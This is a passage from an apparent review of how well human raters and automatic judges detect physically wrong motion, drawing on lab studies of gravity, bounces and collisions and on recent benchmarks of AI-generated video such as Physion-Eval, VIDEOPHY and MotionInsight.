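*Perceiving Natural Speed in Natural Movies* (Kobayashi and Motoyoshi, 2019) used 22 real films, including fountains, people walking and a juggler. These are closer to the scenes people ask video generators for than simple balls on ramps are. Ten observers watched sections of about one second and adjusted the playback speed to find the fastest and slowest versions that still looked natural. For most films, they accepted deviations of up to a factor of two. The range was significantly narrower for films with falling objects or human movement.

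Doubling or halving a film's speed changes its accelerations by a factor of four, because playing it at k times its true speed multiplies every acceleration by k². At half speed, objects fall as if under a quarter of Earth's gravity, and at double speed, as if under four times Earth's gravity.

Water was an exception to the rule about falling objects. Observers accepted a wide range of speeds for fountains, although the water in them falls freely. Kobayashi and Motoyoshi suggest that viewers may attribute a change in speed to how thick the liquid is, just as they could attribute faster or slower tree movement to the wind. Viewers could also attribute it to size, because a fountain played at half speed moves like one four times as tall, and a viewer who doesn't know the fountain's height cannot rule that out. The result fits the earlier finding that people predict water will move more sluggishly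 than it does, although observers here accepted a range of speeds rather than favoring slow ones.

If the same tolerance holds for generated clips, raters' labels will be weak evidence of whether a splash or a waterfall has the right speed, but they should be more reliable for a dropped cup or a somersault. The films were only about 3.4 degrees of visual angle across, so observers might do somewhat better on a full screen.

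### Balls on slopes

A ball that rolls without slipping accelerates at

a = (5/7) g sin θ

where θ is the angle of the slope and g is Earth's gravity. Ceccarelli, La Scaleia and colleagues (2018), in *Rolling Motion Along an Incline*, tested whether people know this relation by sight. In virtual reality, 15 participants saw a ball roll with the acceleration appropriate to a slope of 19, 39 or 60 degrees, but the visible slope was often different. They tilted the slope until the motion looked natural. The median choices were 20, 38 and 47 degrees.

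The first two answers are almost perfect. In the third, people accepted a ball accelerating about 18% too fast for the visible slope. Ceccarelli and colleagues suggest that people may expect acceleration to rise in proportion to the angle, when it levels off as the slope gets steeper.

The slope's starting angle also affected participants' answers. For the fastest ball, the median choice was about 42 degrees when the slope started at 19, and about 54 when it started at the correct 60. Participants made 23 adjustments on average before settling on an answer, and could watch the ball again after each one. A rater who sees a clip once or twice has much less chance to correct a first impression.

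People seemed worse at noticing wrong motion in older experiments. Ceccarelli and colleagues describe one in which viewers thought a sliding square looked most natural when it sped up and then moved at constant speed, and another in which wheels rolling under very different laws of motion looked equally natural. In a third, viewers preferred a marble that followed a common false belief to one that obeyed Newton's laws. Those displays were abstract and had few cues to scale, so Ceccarelli and colleagues tested whether a richer scene would help. It apparently did, though they did not test the same participants on a sparse version.

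### Bounces

In *The psychophysics of bouncing*, Vicovaro, Brunello and Parovel (2023) report the most surprising cases of people accepting wrong motion. They showed 30 people a black disc that fell onto a surface and rebounded, and asked whether it looked like a physical bounce, the motion of a living thing, or neither. They varied gravity and the coefficient of restitution, which is the ratio of rebound speed to impact speed. For a ball dropped on a rigid floor, a ratio above 1 would create energy from nothing.

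When the disc bounced three times, a majority of viewers called the motion a physical bounce only for ratios of 1 or less. When it bounced only once, they barely applied this limit. At the lowest gravity, most answers were "physical bounce" even for a ratio of 1.75, which sends the disc to about three times the height it fell from. An energy violation is obvious when each bounce is higher than the last, but viewers who see only one bounce can't make that comparison. Generated clips last only a few seconds, so many will not show three bounces.

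Viewers were also poor at telling constant-speed motion from accelerated motion. Averaged over the single-bounce displays, they answered "physical bounce" 49% of the time when the disc accelerated properly on the way down and decelerated on the way up, and 37% of the time when it moved at constant speed in each direction.

The result for gravity is harder to interpret. The share of "physical bounce" answers was 26% at Earth's gravity, 45% at a quarter of it and 52% at a sixteenth. Vicovaro, Brunello and Parovel conclude that people prefer gravity weaker than Earth's. But the disc fell only 8.5 centimetres on a blank screen, which takes 0.13 seconds at Earth's gravity. At a sixteenth, it takes 0.53 seconds, the time a real ball needs to fall about 1.4 metres. Viewers who saw the disc as an ordinary ball some distance away would have been right to find the slow version more realistic. The fast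 version may also have been too brief to judge, an explanation Yokosaka and colleagues propose in their work on jumping. The virtual-reality experiment avoids the problem of scale because its room was life-size. Viewers there still often accepted half gravity, but they preferred the ball that fell at the correct gravity.

Vicovaro, Brunello and Parovel also describe an experiment by Twardy and Bingham (2002) in which viewers rated a bouncing ball in a small simulated 3D scene. Naturalness ratings peaked at a restitution of 0.9 and were low for values above 1, in line with the three-bounce result. But the viewers disliked decreases in gravity and were fairly insensitive to increases, the reverse of what La Scaleia and colleagues found. People's tolerance for slow or fast motion evidently depends on the event.

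### Jumps and throws

For a jump, people seem to check whether height and time in the air fit together. Yokosaka, Ujitoko and Kawabe (2024), in *Computational account for the naturalness perception of others' jumping motion*, took jumps from a motion-capture database, displayed them as moving dots on a human figure and rescaled them. They multiplied the height by a factor H and the duration by a factor T, each from 0.50 to 2.01. Since the height of a jump is proportional to gravity times the square of its duration, a rescaled jump implies a gravity of

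g′ = g · H / T²

A jump twice as high therefore fits Earth's gravity if it lasts about 1.4 times as long.

The 32 participants rated how natural the speed looked on a scale from 0 to 1. Average ratings ran from about 0.2 to 0.65 and tended to be highest for combinations of jump height and duration that fit Earth's gravity, even when the jump was much higher or lower than the real one. Motion that was too fast again got lower ratings than motion that was too slow. A jump twice as high in half the time, which implies about eight times Earth's gravity, was rated less natural than a jump half as high in twice the time, which implies about an eighth of Earth's gravity.

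Raters who judge this way would penalize a jump with the wrong gravity (an error of correctness) but would not notice a jump twice the height the person could really reach (an error of fidelity).

In Reitsma and Pollard (2003), *Perceptual Metrics for Character Animation*, viewers detected errors in an animated jumper's horizontal speed more easily than errors in vertical speed, and added acceleration more easily than added deceleration. *Effect of Character Animacy and Preparatory Motion on Perceptual Magnitude of Errors in Ballistic Motion* (Reitsma, Andrews and Pollard, 2008) found that people are more sensitive to some errors in the motion of a figure in flight when the figure looks more human. But according to Vicovaro, Hoyet and colleagues, viewers in 2007 experiments by Majkowska and colleagues missed even large changes in the angular momentum of people in mid-air, which by physical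 law should stay constant until they land.

A thrown ball can follow a physically correct path that doesn't match the thrower's effort. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Motion Editing for Realistic Throwing Animations*, Vicovaro, Hoyet and colleagues recorded an actor throwing a tennis ball and then changed the ball's release speed. Viewers tolerated large increases in speed but were less tolerant of decreases, especially for underarm throws. When the researchers replaced the thrower with a ramp that released the ball at the same speeds and positions, viewers accepted decreases more readily than increases. Adjusting the thrower's movement to suit the new speed did not significantly help.

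The false belief that a thrown ball keeps accelerating after release also seems to affect perception. When Hecht and Bertamini showed viewers animated stick figures and mannequins throwing small objects, the viewers were relatively insensitive to extra acceleration early in the flight. A rater who holds this belief has no reason to mark down a clip with this error, and might even prefer it.

### Collisions

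Kaiser and Proffitt (1987) found that viewers are competent at telling natural collisions from anomalous ones, both with friction and without it, as in outer space. O'Sullivan and colleagues repeated and extended these experiments with larger, three-dimensional balls. A moving ball struck a stationary one off-centre, and the computer altered what happened next. Participants knew that the balls had the same mass and that gravity and friction did not affect their motion.

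With the new display, viewers accepted errors in direction almost twice as large as Kaiser and Proffitt's viewers had. They accepted much larger errors in the path of the striking ball than in the path of the struck one, perhaps because they were watching the struck ball. They also preferred the balls to separate at too wide an angle rather than too narrow. Kaiser and Proffitt's viewers had preferred downward errors, which Kaiser and Proffitt attributed to an expectation of gravity, but in their displays the moving ball always struck from above. When O'Sullivan and colleagues had it strike from below, viewers preferred upward errors, so an expectation of gravity cannot explain the preference.

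Viewers accepted balls that left the collision too fast more readily than balls that left too slowly, although the difference was only borderline significant. On average they accepted a delay of 60 milliseconds between contact and the struck ball's departure, or about a frame and a half at 24 frames per second. Some viewers also accepted a ball that started moving before anything touched it, particularly when the camera angle hid the gap.

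Viewers found spin harder to judge than straight-line speed. When a ball hit a block or a more complicated shape and set it turning, they tolerated larger errors in the rate of spin, and many complained about the difficulty. O'Sullivan and colleagues point out that the task is partly ambiguous. An object that spins at the "wrong" rate would be spinning correctly if it were made of a denser or lighter material, whereas no choice of masses would make the altered motion correct in the collision of two balls. Similarly, the fountain could have been a thicker liquid. A prompt for a generated video seldom specifies density or viscosity, so some of the motions that viewers accepted in these experiments would not be errors in a generated clip, though a bounce off a plain floor that adds energy would still be one.

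Real scenes also contain more than two objects. In earlier experiments that O'Sullivan and colleagues summarize, viewers were less likely to notice a bad collision when it was away from where they were looking or among many similar moving objects. A random spin could hide a bad collision, and viewers sometimes found the result more plausible than the correct motion.

Nobody knows how raters combine several small errors into a judgment of a whole clip. O'Sullivan and colleagues used their curves to predict how acceptable the bounce directions would be in two simulated scenes where bouncing balls were steered toward a target. The average predicted acceptability was almost the same, at 0.89 and 0.88, but the worst bounce scored 0.02 in the first scene and 0.35 in the second. Raters would clearly prefer the second scene if one absurd bounce is enough to lose a comparison, but would barely distinguish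 the two if they judge by general impression.

### Whether realistic pictures hide wrong motion

Most of these displays looked artificial, while current generators can produce nearly photographic images. Realistic images might make people more forgiving of bad physics, or might raise their expectations. *Phenomenal Causality and Sensory Realism* (Meding, Bruijns and colleagues, 2020) tested this with launching displays, in which one object moves up to a second and stops, and the second moves off. People usually see the first object as causing the second to move, but a pause at the moment of contact weakens this impression.

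Nine participants rated three versions on a nine-point scale for how likely it was that something just before had caused the second object to move. One version used flat colored discs. Another used photorealistic billiard balls that rolled but otherwise followed the same simplified motion. The third used the photorealistic balls with realistic motion after contact, so the first ball rebounded slightly and the second slid briefly. The pause ranged from 0 to 400 milliseconds.

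Realistic looks alone lowered the ratings by about 0.4 points compared with the discs, while realistic looks and motion together raised them by about 1.5. Balls with realistic motion and a 100-millisecond pause seemed as causal as those with simplified motion and no pause. Showing the scene in stereoscopic 3D made no consistent difference.

This suggests that photorealism does not excuse wrong motion and may draw attention to it. If so, raters could become somewhat stricter about motion as generated images improve. But the experiment also suggests that viewers can overlook a timing error when the motion is mostly correct, and timing errors may make up a larger share of the physical faults that remain. Both interpretations are tentative because the participants judged causes, not naturalness. Reitsma and O'Sullivan measured tolerance for errors more directly and found no difference between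 abstract displays and realistic but neutral scenes, although some other realistic settings made viewers more tolerant. None of these experiments asked people to choose between a beautiful clip with bad physics and a plain one with good physics, which is the choice that a preference label often records.

### Sizes of error that viewers accepted

The figures below come from different tasks, so they are not directly comparable. In some rows, "accepted" means that a stated share of answers were "natural", and in others it means an adjusted setting or an average threshold.

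| Type of error | Size tolerated | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity too weak, on ramp and in air | Half of Earth's: "natural" in 66.7% of trials | La Scaleia and colleagues |
| Gravity too strong, on ramp and in air | Double Earth's: "natural" in 26.8% of trials | La Scaleia and colleagues |
| Playback speed, most scenes | Up to a factor of about 2 | Kobayashi and Motoyoshi |
| Playback speed, human movement and most falling objects | A significantly narrower range | Kobayashi and Motoyoshi |
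| Slope too shallow for a rolling ball's acceleration | 47° where 60° is correct; almost no error at 19° and 39° | Ceccarelli and colleagues |
| Energy gained in a single bounce | Rebound at up to 1.75 times impact speed, at a sixteenth of Earth's gravity | Vicovaro, Brunello and Parovel |
| Energy gained over three bounces | No majority for "physical bounce" above a ratio of 1 | Vicovaro, Brunello and Parovel |
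| Jump height and duration changed | Wide changes, if the two together fit Earth's gravity | Yokosaka and colleagues |
| Release speed of a person's throw | Large increases; smaller decreases, especially underarm | Vicovaro, Hoyet and colleagues |
| Direction of balls after a collision | Almost twice the error that Kaiser and Proffitt's viewers accepted | O'Sullivan and colleagues |
| Speed of balls after a collision | Larger increases than decreases | O'Sullivan and colleagues |
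| Delay between contact and launch | 60 milliseconds on average | O'Sullivan and colleagues |

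## What people notice when they rate generated video

Experimenters control what is wrong with the motion in a laboratory display, and by how much, but they can't do this with a generated clip, which may contain one fault, several or none, anywhere in the frame. Researchers who study ratings of generated clips so can't measure thresholds. Instead, they ask how often people reject clips that contain a fault, what kinds of fault people name, and how much raters agree.

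### Sixteen untrained viewers

*Physion-Eval*, from March 2026, contains two experiments on clips from five generators: Wan 2.2, Kling 2.5, Sora 2, Hailuo 2.3 and Veo 3.1 Fast. Each generator produced its own version of a real video from that video's first frame and a caption. The third-person videos cover heat, optics, and the motion of objects and fluids. The first-person videos show people working in kitchens.

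In one experiment, 16 untrained viewers made more than 12,000 judgments of whether video clips looked physically realistic. Half the clips were real and half were generated, shown in shuffled order. Viewers were supposed to answer "realistic" unless they saw a clear fault. The researchers had picked scenes whose generated versions contained clear physical faults, so the right answer was always "realistic" for a real clip and "unrealistic" for a generated one. They cut the first 20 frames of every clip because generated videos often show telltale glitches there, and no viewer saw both versions of the same scene.

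The results use a measure called Youden's J:

J = π_R − π_G

Here π_R and π_G are the shares of real and generated clips, respectively, that viewers called realistic. J is 100% if viewers accept every real clip and reject every faulty one, and zero if they accept both kinds equally often. Across generators, J ranged from 24.9% to 37.1% for third-person clips and from 48.4% to 61.8% for first-person clips.

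J is easier to interpret as accuracy. When half the clips are real, the share of correct answers is

(π_R + 1 − π_G)/2 = (1 + J)/2

so viewers were right about 62% to 69% of the time on third-person clips and 74% to 81% of the time on first-person clips. Guessing would give 50%.

Viewers noticed many faults, but *Physion-Eval*'s description of this as reliable detection seems generous for the third-person clips. J alone doesn't show how many faulty clips viewers accepted, because that also depends on how often they accepted real ones. If they accepted 90% of the real clips, they also accepted 53% to 65% of the faulty third-person clips and 28% to 42% of the faulty first-person ones. If they accepted only 70% of the real clips, they accepted 33% to 45% of the faulty third-person clips and 8% to 22% of the faulty first-person ones. Viewers were told to accept anything without a clear fault,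 which makes the 90% case more likely. In either case, they accepted at least a third of the faulty third-person clips, although the researchers had chosen those clips because their faults were clear.

If a rater judges a plausible clip and a faulty one separately at these rates, then picks the one that looks realistic, or picks at random when both or neither do, the plausible clip wins with probability (1 + J)/2. That is the same 62% to 69% for third-person clips, which is enough for a correct majority. If the faulty clip also has the half-point advantage for sharpness from the earlier worked example, and any clip that looks unrealistic loses 2 points, the faulty clip wins about half of the labels at the lowest J, for Kling's third-person clips, and about 35% at the highest. Viewers' strictness hardly changes these results. The results are also averages. Presumably nearly everyone notices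 some faults and almost nobody notices others, and when almost nobody notices the fault, the sharper clip wins however many people vote.

J may also overstate how much physics viewers noticed. All the physically sound clips were real and all the faulty ones were generated, so a viewer who rejected clips for waxy skin or flickering textures would have scored well without considering the motion. Reka's *PhysicalRealismBench*, a competing benchmark, describes the gap between judgments of real and generated clips as a coarse proxy for realism. Comparing faulty generated clips with physically sound generated ones would remove this ambiguity.

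### Which faults escaped them

In third-person clips, viewers were generally best at catching faults in how rigid objects move and solids deform, and worse with heat and optics. In the kitchen clips they did best with cutting, breaking, mixing and soft materials, and worse with heat, friction, and flowing liquids or grains. *Physion-Eval*'s explanation is that a wrong shape is easy to see, while judging heat or light may take expert knowledge. The weakness with liquids fits the laboratory finding that people accept a wide range of speeds for a fountain.

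J depends on the clips as well as the viewers, so these results don't directly show people's blind spots. A low J for reflections could mean that people judge reflections badly, or that generators draw them fairly well and leave only small errors. The researchers treat J mainly as a sign of what viewers can see when they compare phenomena, but when they find that J rises with how rapidly a scene changes, they conclude that generators struggle with rapid change. Both explanations could be true, and separating them would require an independent measure of how wrong each clip was.

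### Ninety trained annotators

The second experiment in *Physion-Eval* aimed to catalogue faults, and it gave people much more help. The 90 annotators had degrees in science or engineering and had studied undergraduate physics. They completed six training sessions and could play clips in slow motion. For each fault, they marked the time to a tenth of a second, chose a category, explained what was wrong and scored the severity. Two people annotated each clip independently, and a senior annotator reviewed both sets of notes and settled disagreements.

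The 83.3% and 93.5% fault rates given earlier come from this procedure. Comparing them with the untrained viewers' results does not show that training closes the gap, because the measures differ. The 83.3% is the share of generated third-person clips in which annotators found something wrong, while J is the difference between two acceptance rates, measured on clips already known to be faulty. The annotators also saw no real clips mixed in with the generated ones, so nobody knows how often the same procedure would report faults in real footage. In addition, two annotators searching independently find more faults than one. If each has a 60% chance of spotting a given fault, the chance that at least one of them does is 84%.

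The annotators found faults in 96.4% of Kling's first-person clips but in only 83.5% of Wan's. Yet of the five generators, Kling had the lowest J among untrained viewers, for both first-person and third-person clips. A generator can evidently make mistakes in nearly every clip and still be the hardest for untrained viewers to catch, so their labels would probably penalize it too little.

In both third-person and first-person clips, sudden changes in an object's texture or fine shape without any physical cause were one of the two most common faults. The other was implausible materials or changes of state in third-person clips, and objects that appear, vanish or turn into something else in first-person clips. Errors of gravity, inertia and momentum, which most of the laboratory experiments studied, had their own category but were not among the top two in either view.

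Generators may make fewer such errors, or annotators may notice fewer of them. We can't tell which from the experiment, because nobody measured the motion in the clips. A person can spot a flickering texture without any sense of momentum, so the high fault rates are weak evidence that raters would notice a ball falling at half of Earth's gravity.

### Automatic judges on the same clips

Ten vision-language models judged the same clips as the untrained viewers. Their best J was 19.1% for third-person clips and 9.8% for first-person ones, well below the human ranges. Gemini 3.0 Pro passed more than 74% of the faulty third-person clips and 90% of the faulty first-person clips.

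Giving the models more frames didn't help. For Kling's third-person clips, Gemini's J fell from 13.7% at one frame per second to 8.1% at ten. Letting models reason longer before answering changed J by at most about 2 percentage points. *Physion-Eval* suggests that the part of the model that processes images never picks up the brief cues, so the model can't reason about them.

The models tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were current in January 2026. Newer models have since replaced them, so the figures do not establish a lasting advantage for people.

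### What agreement between raters measures

Researchers often support their ratings by showing that different raters give similar answers. One common statistic is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o/D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between people who rated the same clip, usually the average squared difference between their scores. D_e is the disagreement expected if scores were shuffled at random among the clips. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

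Another statistic, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between clips and not from differences between raters or from chance. It is higher for an average of several raters, because their individual quirks partly cancel. If one rater's scores have reliability ρ, the average of k raters has reliability

ρ_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Physics Question Scene Graph* (Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot in which six students scored 50 generated clips from 1 to 5, with three students per clip. For *MotionInsight* (Zhan, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 21 trained annotators scored the motion of one named object in each of 6,879 clips, again with three people per clip.

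| Ratings | Quality scored | Alpha | Intraclass correlation, average of three raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pothiraj and colleagues | Objects match the prompt | 0.588 | 0.889 |
| Pothiraj and colleagues | Actions match the prompt | 0.635 | 0.875 |
| Pothiraj and colleagues | Physics | 0.543 | 0.773 |
| Pothiraj and colleagues | Overall | 0.603 | 0.821 |
| Zhan and colleagues | Object stays consistent | 0.798 | not reported |
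| Zhan and colleagues | Motion is continuous | 0.685 | not reported |
| Zhan and colleagues | Physical plausibility | 0.743 | not reported |

Physics had the lowest agreement in the pilot on both statistics. Working backward from 0.773 gives a reliability of about 0.53 for a single student's physics score, so nearly half of the score's variation came from the student or chance rather than the clip. Pothiraj and colleagues noticed that ratings became more opinionated, and so noisier, when a clip broke physical laws, which is when a developer most needs good labels.

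In Zhan and colleagues' data, raters agreed more on physics than on continuity. Training raters and telling them which object to watch may explain some of the difference from the pilot. But alpha, the measure of agreement, also rises when the clips vary more. If the average squared difference between raters' scores for the same clip is 1, alpha is 0.75 when the average for scores paired at random across clips is 4, and 0.5 when it is 2. Zhan and colleagues included 1,166 real clips among the generated ones, which widened the range and probably raised alpha even if raters disagreed just as much about each clip.

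The real clips also make it possible to check whether raters find fault with everything they see, a check that the trained annotators in *Physion-Eval* lacked. These raters evidently don't, since on the hardest scenes they gave real footage an average of 4.81 out of 5 for physical plausibility. Sora 2, the best generator, got 3.51, and Veo 3.1 got 2.25.

### Agreement without correctness

Alpha compares raters only with one another, so an error they all share doesn't lower it. Zhan and colleagues state that their labels aim to record whether motion looks realistic to people, not whether it is correct.

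A rule that makes labels more consistent can discard valid observations. Zhan and colleagues' annotators also chose the causes of each failure from a list of 12. On average, the causes that two annotators both chose made up 61% of the causes that either chose. The final label keeps only the causes that all three annotators selected. If each annotator independently has a 50% chance of spotting a brief violation, the final label will include it one time in eight. In *Physion-Eval*, by contrast, the senior reviewer could keep a fault that only one annotator had found.

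Agreement between raters is still useful because it shows that the scores reflect something in the clips. Plausibility scores from a volunteer who took no part in the annotation or its training had a rank correlation of 0.766 with the annotators' average. General-purpose models did far worse, at 0.246 for GPT-5.4 and 0.166 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The automatic judge supplied with VideoPhy-2, another benchmark, reached 0.302.

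Zhan and colleagues' own judge, also called MotionInsight, reached 0.727. It tracks points on the named object through the clip, estimates the camera's movement separately, and feeds both to a vision-language model trained on the human scores. The same training with ordinary video frames instead of tracked motion gave 0.445, and adding more frames lowered that figure. Much of what people respond to in these clips therefore seems to be motion that sparse frames don't capture.

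Zhan and colleagues then used the judge to choose training pairs for a small version of the generator Wan 2.1. Twenty volunteers preferred the tuned model's motion to the original's 92.9% of the time. That is a large improvement in how the motion looks, but people both supplied the training labels and judged the results, so an error shared by the labelers and the volunteers would have gone unnoticed.

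Zhan and colleagues cite earlier research on video quality to say that the worst local flaw often drives people's judgments. If so, an obvious flaw in a hand could decide a clip's label regardless of whether a ball in the same clip falls realistically.

### Asking questions instead of one verdict

A rater asked whether a clip is "physically realistic" has to decide what to check. In Pothiraj and colleagues' method, a language model sets the checks in advance by using the text prompt to write yes-or-no questions about objects, actions and physics. It also links questions that depend on one another. For a prompt in which mechanical grabbers drop a ball and a block onto pillows, the questions include whether there are two pillows, whether a grabber releases the ball, and whether the pillows visibly deform on impact. A "no" to one question automatically means "no" to every question that depends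 on it. The clip's score is the share of questions answered "yes".

Pothiraj and colleagues designed the method for automatic judges, but they also had people answer 444 of the questions, covering 30 clips, and compared several ways of turning answers into a score. The full method's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with people's overall ratings. The correlation was 0.75 without the links between questions, and 0.68 when three direct scores for objects, actions and physics replaced the detailed questions.

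This is useful because it tests a question format against a simpler alternative with human answers. But 30 clips is a small sample, and by a standard approximation the 95% interval around 0.80 runs from about 0.62 to 0.90. More importantly, the standard of comparison is people's overall impression, so a format can predict it well and still miss the physical errors that people overlook.

Pothiraj and colleagues compared answers to physics questions with physics ratings and found a correlation of only 0.57. The linking rule may partly explain why these two ways of asking people about the same physics gave noticeably different results. Their guidelines for raters include a clip that should show a Newton's cradle, a row of hanging metal balls that knock against one another, but doesn't. The clip gets 3 out of 5 for physics because the scene looks plausible apart from some unnatural ball movement.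 Under the linking rule, every question about how the cradle swings would count as a "no", so the resulting physics score partly measures whether the requested event happened at all.

Good questions can direct people to things they might not think to check. Pothiraj and colleagues give the question-writing model an example in which water flows from a dispenser into a glass. One of the example's questions asks whether the dispenser loses about as much water as the glass gains, but most of the others ask whether something happens, not how fast or how far. A ball that falls under half of Earth's gravity would pass a question about whether it falls. If the question were whether it falls at a realistic speed, raters would still have to rely on intuition.

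The questions are also all phrased so that "yes" is the right answer for a clip without errors, so anyone who tends to say yes will score clips too high. Pothiraj and colleagues saw this tendency in the automatic judges. Even GPT-5.5, the better of the two they tested, matched the human answers on only 64.6% of the physics questions.

*PhyMetric* (Meng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by balancing the answers, so that always answering yes scores 50%. It has eight questions for each of 1,115 scenes. For a scene of a tomato being sliced, the questions include whether the knife touches the tomato and whether the tomato separates after the cut. The judge also receives frames from around the moment in question and a short description of the relevant physical law, the expected order of events and likely failures.

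When Meng and colleagues replaced the specific questions with one generic question about plausibility, all three of their automatic judges fell to chance. The scoring accounts for at least part of this drop. When the correct answers are balanced, a judge that always gives the same reply to the generic question will be right half the time, whatever the clip shows. The comparison also tested only models. Human raters might well benefit from being told what to expect and when to look, but this result doesn't show it.

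### Physics that looks right for the wrong material

Raters can notice some errors only if they know a fact that the picture doesn't show, such as how thick a liquid is. *PhysicsLENS* describes an experiment in which the prompts state such properties. For example, a robot pours from an ordinary teapot, but the prompt specifies that the tea is thick like molasses. Other prompts state how heavy or elastic an object is, or what a surface is like.

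Annotators judged 119 such clips from four generators and rated 47 of them mostly or fully plausible on the scale for visible physics. A separate scale measured whether each clip showed the stated property, and 34 of those 47 (72%) did not. In all four generators' clips, the molasses-like tea poured as if it were thin, and Wan 2.2's version got the top score for plausibility.

Plausible clips were only slightly more likely than the others to show the property stated in the prompt (28% versus 21%). The generator MAGI produced 21 of the 34 plausible clips that did not show it. MAGI had the highest average plausibility, although its robots often barely moved and it completed the requested task in only 6.7% of its clips in this set. With MAGI excluded, half of the plausible clips still did not show the property. People who judge only visible physics can reward a model for attempting very little,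 as did the raters in Wu and colleagues' study who preferred nearly still clips.

The researchers also compared each of these clips with one made from the same first frame and task, but with a description that matched the picture. Stating an unexpected property lowered the average plausibility score by 0.28 points on the four-point scale, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.085). A developer who collected only plausibility scores would have seen little sign of a problem.

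Separate scales at least distinguish the two kinds of failure. No group in the experiment gave a single combined score, so we can't tell how many of the 34 clips ordinary raters would have penalized anyway. A rater who could see the prompt, for example, might have remembered the molasses and lowered the score.

Giving raters a separate scale for physics doesn't guarantee that they judge it separately. In Pothiraj and colleagues' full set of 195 clips, physics scores correlated with overall scores at 0.85, compared with 0.66 for actions and 0.44 for objects. They conclude that physics matters most to people's overall assessment. But the correlation could also be this high if people formed a general impression first and repeated it when asked about physics.

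### Showing a real recording first

Raters who see only the generated clip have to compare a fall with their memory of how things fall. *Physion-Eval* deliberately kept the real and generated versions of a scene apart in its test of untrained viewers, and Pothiraj and colleagues' guidelines have people judge physics by how the real world behaves. Raters could instead watch a real recording of the same set-up before the generated clip.

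Comparing generated video with a real recording should help raters most with speed and timing, where people accept large errors if they see only the generated clip. A fall that looks fine alone may look slow next to a real one. But raters may start to reward similarity to the recording instead of physical correctness, and mark down a correct bounce because it differs from the recorded one. The instructions would have to warn against this, and raters would have to follow them.

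Pothiraj and colleagues took their prompts from Physics-IQ, a benchmark that includes a real video for each prompt. Every generated clip in *Physion-Eval* also has a matching real video. A researcher could show the real video to half of the raters and compare both groups' labels with physical measurements of the generated clips. If seeing the real video corrects raters' mistaken expectations, the group that saw it should reject more clips with measurably wrong motion, without rejecting more clips that differ from the real video but are physically correct.

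## Whether physics ratings measure physics or overall quality

Raters who score a clip once for physics and once for overall quality may be recording the same impression twice. Two sets of results point in opposite directions. In one, physics ratings had almost no relation to automatic scores for how attractive a clip is or how much moves in it. In the other, a model trained to score physical violations also predicted fairly well which clips people like in general. If physics ratings are separate from quality, a developer can get labels about physics just by asking raters for them; otherwise, the developer may be paying for labels that duplicate the quality ratings.

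### Two rounds of ratings

*VIDEOPHY* (Bansal, Lin and colleagues, 2024) collected yes-or-no ratings of clips from 12 video generators. The prompts were short descriptions of materials in contact, such as a bottle toppling off a table. The raters were 14 online workers who had studied high-school physics and passed a qualification test. They saw each clip with its prompt and judged whether it matched the prompt and whether it followed physical commonsense. Three raters judged each test clip, and the majority answer was used. Agreement among raters was 75% on prompt match and 70% on physics.

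Much of the 70% agreement on physics could arise by chance. Only about 31% of the clips passed on physics, so two raters who answered at random at that rate would agree 57% of the time. Corrected for chance, as in Krippendorff's alpha, agreement was about 0.3 for physics and about 0.5 for the prompt, assuming the published figures describe pairs of raters. Bansal and colleagues attribute the variation to raters' differing tolerance for violations in imperfect videos.

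*VIDEOPHY-2* (Bansal, Peng and colleagues, 2025) changed most of the procedure. The prompts describe 197 actions, mostly sports and other physical activities, and the clips came from seven generators. Twelve raters used a five-point scale, again with three raters per clip. They also marked whether each clip followed or broke specific rules, for example that a tennis ball should follow a parabola, and they could add violations of their own. Agreement was 75% to 80% for all the rating tasks together.

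Both projects compared the ratings with the same two automatic measures. One is a classifier that predicts how attractive people will find an image. The other estimates how far the contents of a video move from frame to frame.

| Correlation of physics ratings with | *VIDEOPHY* | *VIDEOPHY-2* |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Amount of motion | −0.8 | 0.002 |
| Match to the prompt | about 0.08 (calculated from the published percentages) | 0.14 |

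Bansal and colleagues conclude from the right-hand column that developers cannot do well on the benchmark just by optimizing for aesthetics and motion. But the results in the left-hand column, which an overlapping team obtained with the same tools, are very different.

The −0.8 correlation probably doesn't describe individual clips. If motion scores follow a bell curve and 31% of clips pass, the strongest possible correlation is about −0.76, reached only if every clip below some amount of motion passes and every clip above it fails. More likely, the figure compares the averages of the 12 generators, and generators that animate more make more mistakes. If so, we can't infer much from it about two clips from the same generator, as with the *LikePhys* correlation.

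Part of the 0.3 for aesthetics comes from the instructions. Some generators produced static scenes, and Bansal and colleagues told raters to count a static scene with grain or speckles as poor physical commonsense, so the physics ratings for those clips partly measured image quality. But raters didn't judge physics on looks alone. The generator Gen-2 had one of the highest aesthetic scores, yet only 27% of its clips passed on physics, slightly below the average.

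The ratings may also depend on which faults raters notice. In *VIDEOPHY-2*, raters found violations of rules about momentum and mass in about 40% of cases, and of rules about reflection and buoyancy in fewer than 20%. Bansal and colleagues take this to mean that generators have relatively mastered reflection and buoyancy. But *Physion-Eval*'s untrained viewers were worse at catching optical faults than mechanical ones, so some of the difference could come from faults in reflections that raters missed.

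### Hiding the prompt from physics raters

In *VIDEOPHY*, raters judged a clip's physics and its match to the prompt on one screen, with the prompt in view. A rater who has just decided that a clip ignores its prompt may be less likely to rate its physics as plausible. Bansal and colleagues therefore split the work into two tasks for *VIDEOPHY-2* and showed the prompt only in the prompt-matching task. They reason that a clip's physics doesn't depend on what the prompt asked for. If a prompt asks for a stone resting on water and the clip shows one falling into a pool, the fall can still be physically plausible.

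The published percentages allow a rough check on whether seeing the prompt biased the earlier ratings. Averaged over the 12 generators, 42.9% of clips matched the prompt, 31.3% passed on physics and 15.3% did both. If the two verdicts were unrelated, 13.4% would have done both. The difference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08, compared with 0.14 after Bansal and colleagues hid the prompt. Yes-or-no answers tend to give lower correlations than five-point scales, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but there is no sign in them that showing the prompt made the two verdicts more correlated.

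Hiding the prompt also has drawbacks. If the prompt asks for tea as thick as molasses, raters who can't see it won't know that thin tea is an error, the kind that *PhysicsLENS* tested. They also can't tell when the generator left out the event the prompt asked for, so a nearly still clip may get a high physics score. *VIDEOPHY-2* deals with this by counting a clip as a success only if it scores at least 4 on both questions.

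### How both results can hold

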